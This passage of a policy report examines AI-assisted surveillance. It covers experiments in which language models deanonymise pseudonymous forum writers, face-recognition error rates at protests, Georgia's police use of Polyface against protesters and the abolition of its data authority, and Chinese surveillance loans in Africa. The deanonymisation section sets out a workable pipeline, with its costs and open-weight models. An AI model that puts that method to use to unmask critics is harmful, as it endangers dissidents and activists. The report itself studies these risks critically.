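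Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance helps governments identify committed opponents. People hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent, so without surveillance it cannot tell these opponents from people with mild complaints. It buys general goodwill with public services instead, which is expensive. With surveillance, it can arrest the committed opponents and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that counties completed at different times, and found more spending on public security, more arrests of activists and less spending on public goods.

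Both models describe authoritarian governments and need adjusting for hybrid regimes. Neither includes courts and newspapers that still function, which make repression harder. A hybrid regime also starts with more information about its opponents, because the leading ones stand for election and give interviews. But it lacks information about the people behind those leaders, such as donors, drivers and the administrators of local chat groups. Software that reads everybody's messages is well suited to finding those people.

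### Naming anonymous writers

Many critics in hybrid regimes write under pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can identify pseudonymous writers. In its method, a model first extracts clues about identity from a person's posts, such as occupation, city and interests. A search finds the most similar profiles in a large pool of candidates. A stronger model reasons about the closest ones and chooses one or none. The system then estimates its confidence in each match so that the user can discard weak ones.

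Precision is the share of a system's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of the people sought whom it finds. An agency that wants few false accusations can insist on high precision, but it will then find fewer people.

In one experiment, researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave what remained to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer 86 times, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. At that price, attempting to identify 10,000 anonymous accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000.

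In a larger experiment, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The four-stage method reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision. An older method, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, reached 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, since similarity search alone reached 4.4%. Recall fell slowly as the pool grew, from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000 at 90% precision. Extrapolating the trend gives about 45% among a million.

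The 0.1% figure understates the older method, which needs orderly data such as ratings and dates. The gap is much smaller on such data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the Netflix problem with very few ratings per person, and the agents identified 79.2%, against 56.0% for a classical method. Language models have improved on older techniques for tidy records, and they have made it practical to identify people from ordinary writing, which barely worked before.

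Lermen and colleagues give several reasons why real targets would be harder to identify. Some of the people in their experiments had linked a forum account to their LinkedIn page, so they evidently did not care much about anonymity, and the researchers say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. Other experiments split one person's Reddit history in two and matched the halves, which resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one. People who reveal less are also harder to identify. Among Reddit users who discussed films, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those with one film in common between the two halves and 48.1% for those with ten or more. Most of the experiments also searched only for people who were in the pool.

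The last point is especially important for police work, because many anonymous critics will not appear in whatever pool the police hold. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, the method would still find at least 9% of the matchable accounts at 90% precision. This estimate is fragile because that precision allows only about one wrong match per million unmatchable accounts, and the test included only about 5,000 of them. Even with no errors in 5,000 cases, the true error rate could be hundreds of times higher than the estimate allows.

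Wen and Li (2026) show in *AgentDoxx* that AI's ability to identify people from anonymised interviews depends heavily on their public traces. They had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, then removed the direct identifiers. The best of their 15 set-ups identified between 47% and 48% of these people. Two of those set-ups used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which a ministry could run without a provider being able to refuse the request. In 1,250 real anonymised interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true figure could be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic, which published the interviews, has an answer key.

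Deleting names gives people little protection. Wen and Li masked names and other named entities in a sample of interviews that AI models could identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. In six set-ups, keeping only the answers that the model marked as confident raised the share that were correct from 18–45% to 89–97%, so an agency could automatically discard most of the wrong guesses.

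A government also has data these researchers lacked. It may hold a register of SIM card owners, identity card records and telephone location data, and it can order a local company to reveal who runs an account without using AI. The researchers' figures are probably too high for a cautious activist facing an outsider with a web browser, but may be too low for one facing the interior ministry.

### Poor data

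Some political scientists doubt that AI works well for repressive governments. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which software needs examples of dissent to learn to recognise it, but people who fear punishment supply few. An early abstract of the paper, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that in an experiment with Chinese censorship data, accuracy fell as earlier repression increased. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) adds that machine learning errors tend to reinforce themselves, and that autocracies lack the open criticism that would expose them.

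Law describes how users of Chinese platforms replace forbidden words with puns, homophones and allusions faster than censorship software can keep up. Foreign posts only partly fill the gap, because people on X do not use the same coded language. Human censors therefore still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

The objection applies most directly to software that a state trains on its own censorship records. A general-purpose language model has already been trained on text from around the world, and an officer can describe in ordinary words what it should look for, though it will still miss new local slang. The objection is also weaker where people still speak fairly freely. Kenyans argue about politics on the radio and on X under their own names, so police there would have plenty of examples to work with. If repression grew worse and people stopped talking, the data would become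 less useful, but the police would already have an archive of what people had said before.

### Swahili, Luganda and Georgian

Smaller languages pose a separate problem. Lermen and colleagues, like Wen and Li, worked with English text, so their results do not show how well a model follows an argument in Swahili, Luganda or Georgian. Language models learn largely from text on the internet, which has far more English than Luganda. Speech is harder still, because the software has to transcribe it first. Callers in Kampala may switch between Luganda and English within a sentence, over a bad line, and any mistake in the transcript carries over into the analysis. A ministry could measure these errors by having a few officers check several hundred transcripts, but outsiders cannot do so without the recordings.

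Such languages also cost more to process, because models split unfamiliar words into more tokens. If the same messages took three times as many tokens in Georgian, the bill for Luna would rise from $150 to $450 a day.

An AI tool could handle Luganda badly and still save nearly all the labour of reading messages. Suppose a model wrongly flags one message in 1,000 out of 50 million a day. Nine clerks could check the 50,000 false flags at five seconds each. If the model wrongly flagged ten times as many, the work would take 87 clerks, which is still one per cent of the number needed to read every message.

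Poor accuracy mostly harms the people whom the software misreads. *The frightening future (i.e. present) of AI surveillance* describes an informal experiment on leaked search histories, in which the model Claude inferred an inner struggle from one user's searches for both Catholic saints and gay male models. A reader objected that this relied on stereotypes and that the person might simply be a pious gay Catholic. In a country that punishes homosexuality, an officer who received that inference might not consider whether the struggle was real.

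### Too few officers

Reading is only part of police work. Suppose the clerks' checks leave 500 people a day whom the police want to question, and each visit takes two officers half a day. The visits would occupy 500 officers, many times more than the checking. AI therefore mostly shifts the shortage of staff from reading to questioning people in person.

Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's total spending on public security. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that spending at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, above the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. AI can make monitoring cheaper even as total spending rises, because better leads give a government more reason to employ officers. Xu found that security budgets rose after counties installed the new systems, and Dragu and Lupu's model predicts more repression as its cost falls.

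Some forms of control need no officers. After microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing immortality in September 2025, one WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it. According to Law, the message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Software can also suspend or slow down any number of accounts. Arrests still take many staff, so an understaffed agency will probably arrest a few people and block many more. Fear may also make people comply, although Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that the extra compliance from new surveillance in China wore off as people got used to it.

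### False alarms in a crowd

False alarms are a bigger problem for face recognition than for text, because each alert may send officers into a crowd to stop somebody. If 50,000 people march past cameras and 20 of them are on a police watchlist, a system that detects 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce about 18 correct alerts and 50 false ones.

The system finds 18 of the 20 listed marchers. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 49,980, or about 50 people. The police therefore receive about 68 alerts, of which 26% are correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise the system as 99.9% accurate on people who are not listed. Most alerts are wrong because there are about 2,500 unlisted marchers for every listed one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones.

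The result changes considerably with the circumstances.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 marchers, 20 listed, 0.1% false alarm rate | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| The same, 0.01% false alarm rate | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| The same, 1% false alarm rate | 18 | 500 | 3% |
| 50,000 marchers, 200 listed, 0.1% false alarm rate | 180 | 50 | 78% |
| A million passers-by, 20 listed, 0.1% false alarm rate | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |

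Cameras that run all day in a busy station perform far worse than the same cameras at an opposition rally, where the police may have many of those present on a watchlist. Misuse also does the most political damage at such rallies.

Barez and colleagues propose tools that would let people disguise their faces from software. They argue that these tools would help even if the state stayed ahead, because a partial loss of accuracy can make repression harder or create doubt in court. If disguises halved the detection rate at the march, 9 of the 59 alerts police received would be correct, or 15%.

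This reasoning assumes that wrong alerts are a problem for the police, as they are when officers have to justify arrests to a judge. But a force that wants to frighten people off the streets loses little by stopping the wrong protester, who may also stay at home next time.

### How accurate face recognition is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced that its software had come first in NIST's searches for a person in police photographs of 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors in a border-photograph test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is the company's own account, and the ranking compares its software with competitors' without measuring how often it would be wrong at a march. Still, a search of 12 million people's photographs is on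 the scale of a whole country's population.

Most of those photographs are cooperative, meaning the person faces the camera in decent light. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that false negatives, or missed matches, depend strongly on image quality. In conference slides, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother raised the possibility that low-quality images also cause false positives when they fall outside the range an algorithm's developers designed it for. A frame from a street camera, taken from above as someone turns away, is well outside that range.

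Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often varied by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. With good-quality photographs, they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates of missed matches varied much less, often by a factor below three. These results are seven years old, and NIST expected the most accurate algorithms to show smaller differences. IDEMIA Public Security now reports a top-tier result for fairness in false positives.

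The difference in false alarm rates between populations matters to any African government that buys a system based on tests of other populations. Suppose a vendor measured the 0.1% false alarm rate among Eastern Europeans, and the true rate among marchers in Nairobi is ten times higher. The march then produces 500 false alerts instead of 50, and 3% of the alerts are right. If the rate is a hundred times higher, the march produces about 5,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 200 is right. A ministry can avoid this by testing the software on its own population before buying it or by choosing one of the better algorithms, but a buyer who cares mainly about price may do neither.

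### From a test to a ministry

In a laboratory test of facial recognition software, the testers decide which photographs to use and how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. In practice, the police decide how sensitive the system should be, whom to put on the watchlist and what to do about a doubtful match. A test can show what the software can do, but not whether a ministry has bought it, connected it to a usable set of photographs or trained anybody to run it. Feldstein found that many governments were disappointed with their AI surveillance, which suggests that they often fail at these steps.

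The way police use facial recognition software can make it less accurate, as happened in Britain. All British police forces can compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government commissioned an independent test of the software in the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found that the software wrongly matched women, and Black and Asian people, significantly more often than white men. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the police had known of the bias for more than a year and had argued successfully against a more accurate setting because it produced fewer potential suspects.

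Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is independent and meets the Home Office and police regularly. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of the bias in the technology only the week before, and called this disappointing.

Barez and colleagues argue that many jurisdictions lack the forensic capacity to check whether opaque systems comply with the law, and that better technical tools would make legal rules enforceable. The British case suggests that regulators first need access to test results. The ICO had the expertise, and a laboratory had already done the testing, but the police and the Home Office had not shared the results. If the Kenyan police had commissioned such a test, the commissioner there would have a weaker claim to see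 it, because Kenyan regulations treat police work as national security.

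## Georgia: face recognition at protests and the end of the data protection authority

Unlike Britain's data protection authority, which learned late that police face recognition software was biased, Georgia's heard early on that the police were using such software against protesters. About a year later, the Georgian authority no longer existed. Public records, court files and interviews document most of what happened in between, although the government disputes a central part of this account.

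### A Russian system bought in stages

In 2013 the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which runs Georgia's police, began buying a face recognition system called Polyface from Papillon, a Moscow company. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced*, an investigation based on tender documents, court footage and interviews, traces six contracts since then. The 2018 contract let 30 officials use the system at once and provided for Russian staff to train them. The 2024 contract removed that limit. That year the ministry also asked for a way to search images loaded from social media, and in October it obtained a perpetual licence. The newest version arrived in early June 2025.

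Polyface identifies people by comparing their faces with civil registry photographs, which it accesses through a database called the Unified Information Bank. The principle of purpose limitation is meant to control this kind of reuse. Polyface can also hold a watchlist, a function the ministry has had since 2013.

The United States sanctioned Papillon and blacklisted 3DiVi, the Russian firm behind Polyface's algorithm, for supporting Russian operations in occupied Ukraine, according to Biometric Update's *Georgia's surveillance cameras under scrutiny amid anti-government protests*. Neither measure stopped the delivery in June 2025. Russian law requires Papillon to cooperate with Russia's security services on demand, but AlgorithmWatch found no confirmation that the services have seen Georgian data.

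### New cameras and higher fines

Georgian Dream, the ruling party since 2012, claimed a majority in the disputed parliamentary election of October 2024. The prime minister then suspended accession talks with the European Union until 2028, and from 28 November protesters gathered every day on Rustaveli Avenue, outside the parliament in Tbilisi.

In a letter of 13 December, the director of the Public Safety Command Center 112, the ministry agency that runs the public cameras, reported damage to 115 of them in the first week of protests. The centre bought 30 new ones that can recognise faces and emotions, according to the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, or GYLA (2025). The damage could reasonably explain those 30 cameras, but from December 2024 the ministry and the city of Tbilisi spent about $1.2 million on cameras and licences, including 251 face recognition cameras from the Chinese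 company Dahua. These figures come from procurement records reviewed by the investigative outlet OCCRP and cited in Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026).

By April 2026 the ministry had counted 9,822 networked cameras across the country, but that total is a poor guide to the reach of face recognition. It includes 2,589 number-plate readers, and many of the other 7,233 cameras may never get a usable picture of a face. But Polyface does not need a camera with built-in face recognition, because an operator can give it a recording from any camera that zoomed in closely enough. The cameras around the parliament can zoom in that closely. IDFI's *Massive Surveillance of Protesters and Inadequate Response* (2025) counted more than 40 on the building's front and around it, about 15 of them steerable and with a powerful zoom.

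In December 2024 parliament also banned face coverings at demonstrations and raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari (about $1,850). The new fine was more than two months' average income, which was 2,212 lari a month according to Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025).

### From the camera to the bank account

IDFI, a Georgian group that campaigns for open government, helped protesters with complaints about the fines and used their case files to describe how police identify people. An operator steers a camera and zooms in until a protester's face is sharp. After the demonstration, the police ask the 112 centre for the recording, giving no legal ground beyond "official necessity". An officer uploads it to what the files call a "special electronic program" and obtains a name. The police then write up the offence. From February 2025, detectives in groups of two to eight often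 delivered the paperwork to people's homes at night. The head of the Tbilisi police had asked for their help because there were so many cases.

AlgorithmWatch describes the case of a lecturer in her forties, whom it calls Nino. In mid-March 2025 a judge's assistant phoned to summon her over a protest two and a half months earlier. At the hearing she saw a video of herself trying to cross a road while other people came from the opposite side. The court fined her 5,000 lari for starting a blockade. It never sent her the ticket, and five months later she found her bank accounts frozen. She raised the money from supporters in half an hour, but waited several weeks to regain access to her accounts.

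In Amnesty International's *Anatomy of Repression* (2026), other protesters said that they missed the deadline to appeal because nobody had notified them of the fine, and that the authorities froze even their public transport cards. According to IDFI, judges fined anyone who had walked on the road during a demonstration, even if others had blocked it an hour earlier.

People who kept going to protests could be fined each time. Between February and September 2025 the ministry fined Gota Chanturia, a teacher, 73 times. Amnesty International puts his total at 315,000 lari and Human Rights Watch at 365,000. The higher figure, about $135,000, is right if every fine was the standard 5,000 lari.

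The number of people fined is less certain. Amnesty International reports that GYLA had counted 2 million lari in fines by March 2025, which would be only 400 fines at the full rate. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian human rights organisation, wrote around that time that the ministry had fined thousands of people on the basis of recordings. GYLA may have counted only the cases it knew of, and the ministry publishes too little to establish how many people were fined.

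The old limit of 30 operators would have been enough for either figure. If a search took five minutes, 30 people could run 2,880 searches in an eight-hour day. The police were short of staff to deliver the fines well before they would have needed more licences, so the new contract probably contributed little to the first wave of penalties. Unlimited licences would matter more if the ministry wanted to search a large crowd live.

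### What the police have admitted

The government says it uses face recognition only at airports and border crossings, on an EU-funded system from the Japanese company NEC. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported this in February 2025, according to Civil.ge's *RFE/RL's Investigation Explores Concerns Over Georgia's Expanding Surveillance System*. The same investigation traced Polyface to the ministry's forensic department, and the contracts alone do not rule out that the department bought it for ordinary criminal cases.

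The court files make the government's account hard to believe. IDFI found that police officers at first told judges they had personally identified protesters with the special electronic program. Later files contained statements by officers who had uploaded the recordings to it. None of the officers used the words "face recognition", but it is hard to see how else a program could produce a stranger's name from a video. The defence lawyer Nika Simonishvili also told AlgorithmWatch that a prosecutor once let slip "We use Artificial Intelligence" before a colleague silenced her, though one lawyer's memory of a remark is weaker evidence than the officers' own statements.

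It is unclear whether the cameras pick out faces automatically. IDFI watched about 20 hours of recordings from two steerable cameras and concluded that an operator had controlled them by hand. AlgorithmWatch interpreted one clip as automatic or semi-automatic because the camera paused on each face for a few seconds before moving on, but an operator could produce the same movement. In a January 2025 recording that GYLA found in a court file, the camera followed one protester and zoomed in on the document they were reading, the news site Civil.ge reported in *GYLA*. This also suggests manual control. The fines arrived weeks later, which fits searches of stored video better than live alerts.

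| Claim | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry owns Polyface, and its 2024 contract has no operator limit | Procurement documents | Strong |
| Polyface can search civil registry photographs | Tender documents | Strong, as evidence of what it can do |
| Police identified protesters with face recognition | Officers' statements in court files, lawyers' accounts | Strong, though the government says it uses the technology only at borders |
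| Software identified people live in the crowd | One clip, which other footage does not support | Weak |
| The ministry put activists on a watchlist | Polyface has the function; no known example | Unproven |

### Two inspections and eight complaints

This police work fell within the data protection authority's remit. Parliament of Georgia's *Law of Georgia on Personal Data Protection* (2023) exempts national security, defence and intelligence work, but the Social Justice Center notes that it covers the police when they deal with administrative offences, minor offences that included blocking a road. The law's list of purposes for which an agency may process biometric data includes crime prevention but not administrative offences, although it also allows other cases "directly provided for by law".

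On 6 February 2025 parliament filled that gap by allowing police to photograph, fingerprint and record people to identify administrative offenders. The Social Justice Center considers that this created a formal basis for face recognition but did not make its use proportionate. Some of the protests, including Nino's, took place before the change.

Four days later GYLA asked the authority, the Personal Data Protection Service, to find out whether the ministry had assessed the risks beforehand and who had access to the electronic program. On 18 February the authority opened two inspections, one of the 112 centre's cameras on Rustaveli Avenue and one of the ministry's program. In March, after GYLA publicly criticised it, the authority said it could not give a preliminary assessment until it had finished the inspections, according to InterPressNews' *Personal data protection service*.

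Eight protesters also complained individually with IDFI's help. The authority asked seven of them to correct formal defects. After they did, it refused to examine any of the eight complaints because the courts were still hearing the cases about the fines. IDFI objected that a court deciding whether someone blocked a road does not decide whether the police identified that person lawfully. The objection is convincing, because lawyers told Human Rights Watch that nobody questioned the officers who had identified protesters in court. As a result, neither the courts nor the authority examined how the police had obtained the names.

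The procedure the authority chose also had no deadline. According to the Social Justice Center, the authority must decide an individual complaint within three months, but this limit does not apply to inspections it opens itself. Ten months after the authority opened the inspections, parliament voted to abolish it. Neither inspection has led to a known finding, and the Democracy Research Institute wrote in July 2026 that GYLA had never received a substantive answer.

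Georgian law requires a log of every access to video recordings, with the time and the user's name. The data protection authority's report for 2024, quoted by IDFI, described missing or incomplete logs at law enforcement agencies. Londa Toloraia, a former head of the supervisory body, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that agencies had handled footage illegally in 80% of the cases it reviewed between 2018 and 2020. She added that police recordings tended not to exist when they might have shown misconduct by an officer.

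The state reorganised the supervisory body in 2022. IDFI writes that local and international institutions saw this less as a reform than as persecution of its head, Toloraia. Her successors therefore had reason to think they could lose their jobs if they confronted the police. IDFI also criticised the body for "fearful caution" towards law enforcement throughout its existence, so the fear may predate 2022.

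### A vote of 78 to 1

On 17 November 2025 the speaker of parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, announced that the State Audit Office would take over the authority's work. He said the change would save resources and that the Audit Office, as a constitutional body, was much more independent, according to BM.ge's *Personal Data Protection Service to be abolished* (2025). On 17 December parliament adopted the law by 78 votes to 1, according to Parliament of Georgia's *The Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Personal Data Protection Service to be annulled* (2025). The same package abolished the Anti-Corruption Bureau. Most opposition parties had refused to take their seats after the 2024 election, which explains much of the margin. The authority ceased to exist on 2 March 2026.

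Papuashvili's argument about independence has some force, because a body named in the constitution is harder to remove than the authority was. The savings are less clear, because the Audit Office would receive the authority's 2026 allocation and also pay compensation to the authority's staff, according to the explanatory note to the bill, Parliament of Georgia's *განმარტებითი ბარათი*. The note gives the authority's 2025 budget as 9 million lari. The bill's sponsors listed only the Audit Office as a participant in the drafting.

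The law also ended the posts of all the authority's staff, including its head, much as in the Hungarian reorganisation that the EU's Court of Justice ruled against. That ruling does not bind Georgia, but Georgia was a candidate for EU membership at the time of the vote, and the explanatory note states that the bill does not conflict with EU law.

### The State Audit Office since March 2026

Parliament of Georgia's *Law of Georgia on State Audit Office* (2008), as amended, prohibits anyone from interfering with the Audit Office's decisions. Parliament elects the Auditor General for five years on the speaker's nomination, so a single party that controls parliament can choose the Auditor General.

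The office's other duties are a bigger problem. The article that makes it responsible for data protection also requires it to monitor grants and party finances and to apply Georgia's Foreign Agents Registration Act. For those tasks it can demand sensitive personal data from institutions, companies and private individuals. An organisation like GYLA would now have to take a complaint about police cameras to the office that checks its grants.

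The public record shows that the State Audit Office has taken over the work but has not yet used its powers against the police. In May 2026 its deputy head told a parliamentary committee that it had held the new functions since 2 March. Its planned budget for the year had risen from 27.9 to 40.2 million lari to cover those functions, the Anti-Corruption Bureau's work and a new financial transparency department, according to Parliament of Georgia's *The Budget and Finance Committee Reviewed the State Audit Office's 2027 Budget* (2026).

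A month later the Auditor General presented an annual report on 44 audits. The summary in Parliament of Georgia's *Budget and Finance Committee Heard the State Audit Office's 2025 Activity Report* (2026) does not mention personal data. The omission proves little, since the report covered 2025. The report on 2026 will be a better test, and parliament would hear it in mid-2027 if it keeps to the same calendar. There is no public sign that the office has continued the two inspections.

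### How much face recognition reduced the protests

The people AlgorithmWatch interviewed agree that the protest crowds shrank, but no published counts show when or by how much. AlgorithmWatch argues that the cameras broke the protest movement, which force had failed to do. "Broke" is too strong, because the same article describes hundreds and perhaps thousands of people still gathering on Rustaveli Avenue every evening in June 2026.

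Violence alone does not seem to have reduced the crowds. The Public Defender, Georgia's human rights ombudsperson, recorded 282 cases of physical abuse, and police detained at least 486 people in November and December 2024, yet the protests spread to 37 of the country's 55 cities. The interviewees said people began to stay away after the fines arrived in early 2025. This timing suggests that identification mattered, but two other changes made being identified cost protesters more. Parliament had just multiplied the fine by ten, and the government later seized the accounts of the funds that had been paying people's fines. Elene, who monitored court footage for protesters, said that at first a fine "felt almost like a badge". Nino said far fewer people came once the funds were gone.

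People also gave several reasons for stopping. Tamuna, a student, said fear of being identified was one of her main reasons, and that she felt it more after the authorities banned masks. Shako, a civil servant with three small children, stopped when blocking a road or pavement became a criminal offence and he heard about the cameras. Erekle, a teacher, moved from the road to the pavement and then further back as each new law passed. Luka, a winemaker, has three fines and still goes. A journalist writing about surveillance is more likely to find people who fear it than people who stopped because they were tired after months of protest.

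Later laws made face recognition software less necessary because police could arrest people on the spot without knowing their names. From October 2025 police could detain people for blocking a road or covering their faces, and courts could imprison repeat offenders for up to two years. In December parliament extended the restrictions to pavements. Amnesty International reports that these measures also failed to end the protests. People whom police had detained for standing on Rustaveli Avenue moved to smaller streets nearby.

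Face recognition probably mattered most from early 2025 to autumn 2025, when it allowed the police to fine people who had never spoken to an officer. The Social Justice Center points out that police could have checked papers on the spot, but doing so in a large and angry crowd would have taken many more officers. The same software would probably have deterred far fewer people if the fine had still been 500 lari and the support funds had been solvent. Nobody has the data to quantify its contribution.

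### What the Glukhin ruling would mean for Georgia

Protesters who lose in the Georgian courts can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which has already ruled on a similar case. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for demonstrating without notice. The European Court found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

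Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The Court accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly and because the government did not deny it. The Georgian government says it uses the technology only at borders, and the delay of several weeks would weaken any argument based on how quickly the police identified a Georgian applicant. But the applicant could produce more evidence than Glukhin had, namely the Polyface contracts and the officers' statements about the electronic program.

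The Court also requires detailed rules on when police may use face recognition, with strong safeguards against abuse. It strongly doubted that Russian law met this standard, because the law allowed biometric processing in connection with any judicial proceedings and the government could point to no supervision or remedies. Georgia's open-ended clause on other cases provided for by law is similarly weak, and the Democracy Research Institute adds that the power to match faces rests on ministerial orders. Georgia could once have cited an independent authority as a safeguard, but it would now have to cite the Audit Office.

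The Georgian government's best argument would be that its fines are for blocking a road, whereas the Court stressed that nobody had accused Glukhin of obstructing traffic, damaging property or committing violence. That argument could succeed against someone who organised a long blockade. It would be much weaker against Nino, who was crossing the street, or Chanturia's father, whom the ministry fined for standing on roads that the police had in some cases already closed. The Court weighs the seriousness of the offence against the intrusion, and it gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, including attendance at a peaceful protest. The state would probably lose most of the Georgian cases.

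Russia stopped taking part in Glukhin's case in 2022, the year it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Georgia is still a party and would be bound by a judgment against it. Glukhin's case took three and a half years, from his application in January 2020 to the Court's ruling in July 2023, which awarded him €9,800 in damages. At that pace, a Georgian who applied in mid-2025 would have a judgment around the end of 2028.

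## Camera networks and biometric databases

In Georgia, tender documents showed what the police had bought, and court files showed how they had used it. Researchers who study African states usually have only incomplete records of purchases. The fullest collection is *Smart city surveillance in Africa*, which the UK-based Institute of Development Studies published on 12 March 2026 with the African Digital Rights Network. The network is a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries.

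### Two billion dollars in eleven countries

The study covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Researchers who know each country wrote its report. They looked only at systems that monitor public spaces and recognise faces or number plates, not at spyware or telephone interception. The Open Society Foundation, which funds human rights work, paid for the study, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

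The researchers found that the 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion, most of it on Chinese systems. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The real total is certainly higher, because the researchers had no figures for two of the countries and the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete.

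Nigeria spent the most in total largely because of its large population. It spent about $2 per inhabitant, compared with about $4 in Kenya and roughly $350 in Mauritius, which has some 1.3 million people.

The figures for individual countries are also shaky. In *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), a release on an earlier study of five countries, the institute said that Zambia had spent over $250 million on Chinese camera systems. That would put Zambia ahead of Kenya, yet the 2026 study ranks Kenya third. Perhaps the earlier study counted whole projects, including telecommunications equipment, or perhaps Zambia is one of the two countries without a figure in 2026. Biometric Update's *Surveillance report opts for vague biometrics fear over specificity*, a trade-press account of the earlier study, gives $350 million or more for Zambia, so a single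 country's total could be wrong by $100 million.

Tony Roberts, who co-edited the study, has suggested that the whole African market could reach $10 billion, according to ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes. Multiplying the 11 countries' $2 billion by five, to cover all 55 countries on the continent, gives the same figure. But the 11 include Nigeria, Egypt, Algeria and Kenya, four of Africa's larger economies, so the other 44 have probably spent less on average.

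### Loans tied to the equipment

Chinese firms usually sell these systems as a "safe city" package of cameras, software, a command centre and training. Governments rarely pay for them from their own budgets. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million soft loan from China Eximbank, a state bank. The borrower must spend the loan on Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services.

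ADF Magazine puts a typical purchase at 2,000 to 5,000 cameras. If a $250 million loan bought 5,000 cameras, each would cost $50,000, far more than a camera is worth, so most of the money must go on the command centre, network, software and servicing. The price of a contract is therefore a poor guide to how many cameras are installed.

*China is helping build Africa's cities* (Polity, 2026) describes a study of Chinese financing in six African cities, which found that loans made up almost 89% of the money and that two state banks provided nearly 94% of the lending. Digital projects often had better terms than roads or buildings, but lenders often tied them to Chinese suppliers. A finance minister may well accept such an offer without asking whether the police need face recognition.

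Wairagala Wakabi, the study's other editor, said in *AI*, an April 2026 CIVICUS interview, that parliaments rarely learn how the systems work or who can see the data. Wakabi added that the buyer then depends on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades. A vendor could use this dependence to insist on limits, but the study gives little reason to think that any has. Governments can also refuse the package, as Malawi did, according to the institute's 2023 release. Guinea signed a $56 million agreement the day after the 2026 study came out.

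### Whether the cameras reduce crime

The researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries. Roberts has said that no government tried to measure the effect, so the cameras may have prevented some crime without anyone recording it. Court records are firmer evidence, and CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study, reports that they show few prosecutions that relied on the footage. Police may also use recordings as leads that never appear in court, but a system that caught many robbers ought to have produced more of these prosecutions.

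Huawei says that crime in the region fell by 46% after it installed its system in Nairobi, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. Without a comparison with similar places that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell what caused the fall. The best general evidence is a review by Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) of four decades of studies, most of them British or American. It found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with areas without. The effect was strongest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime.

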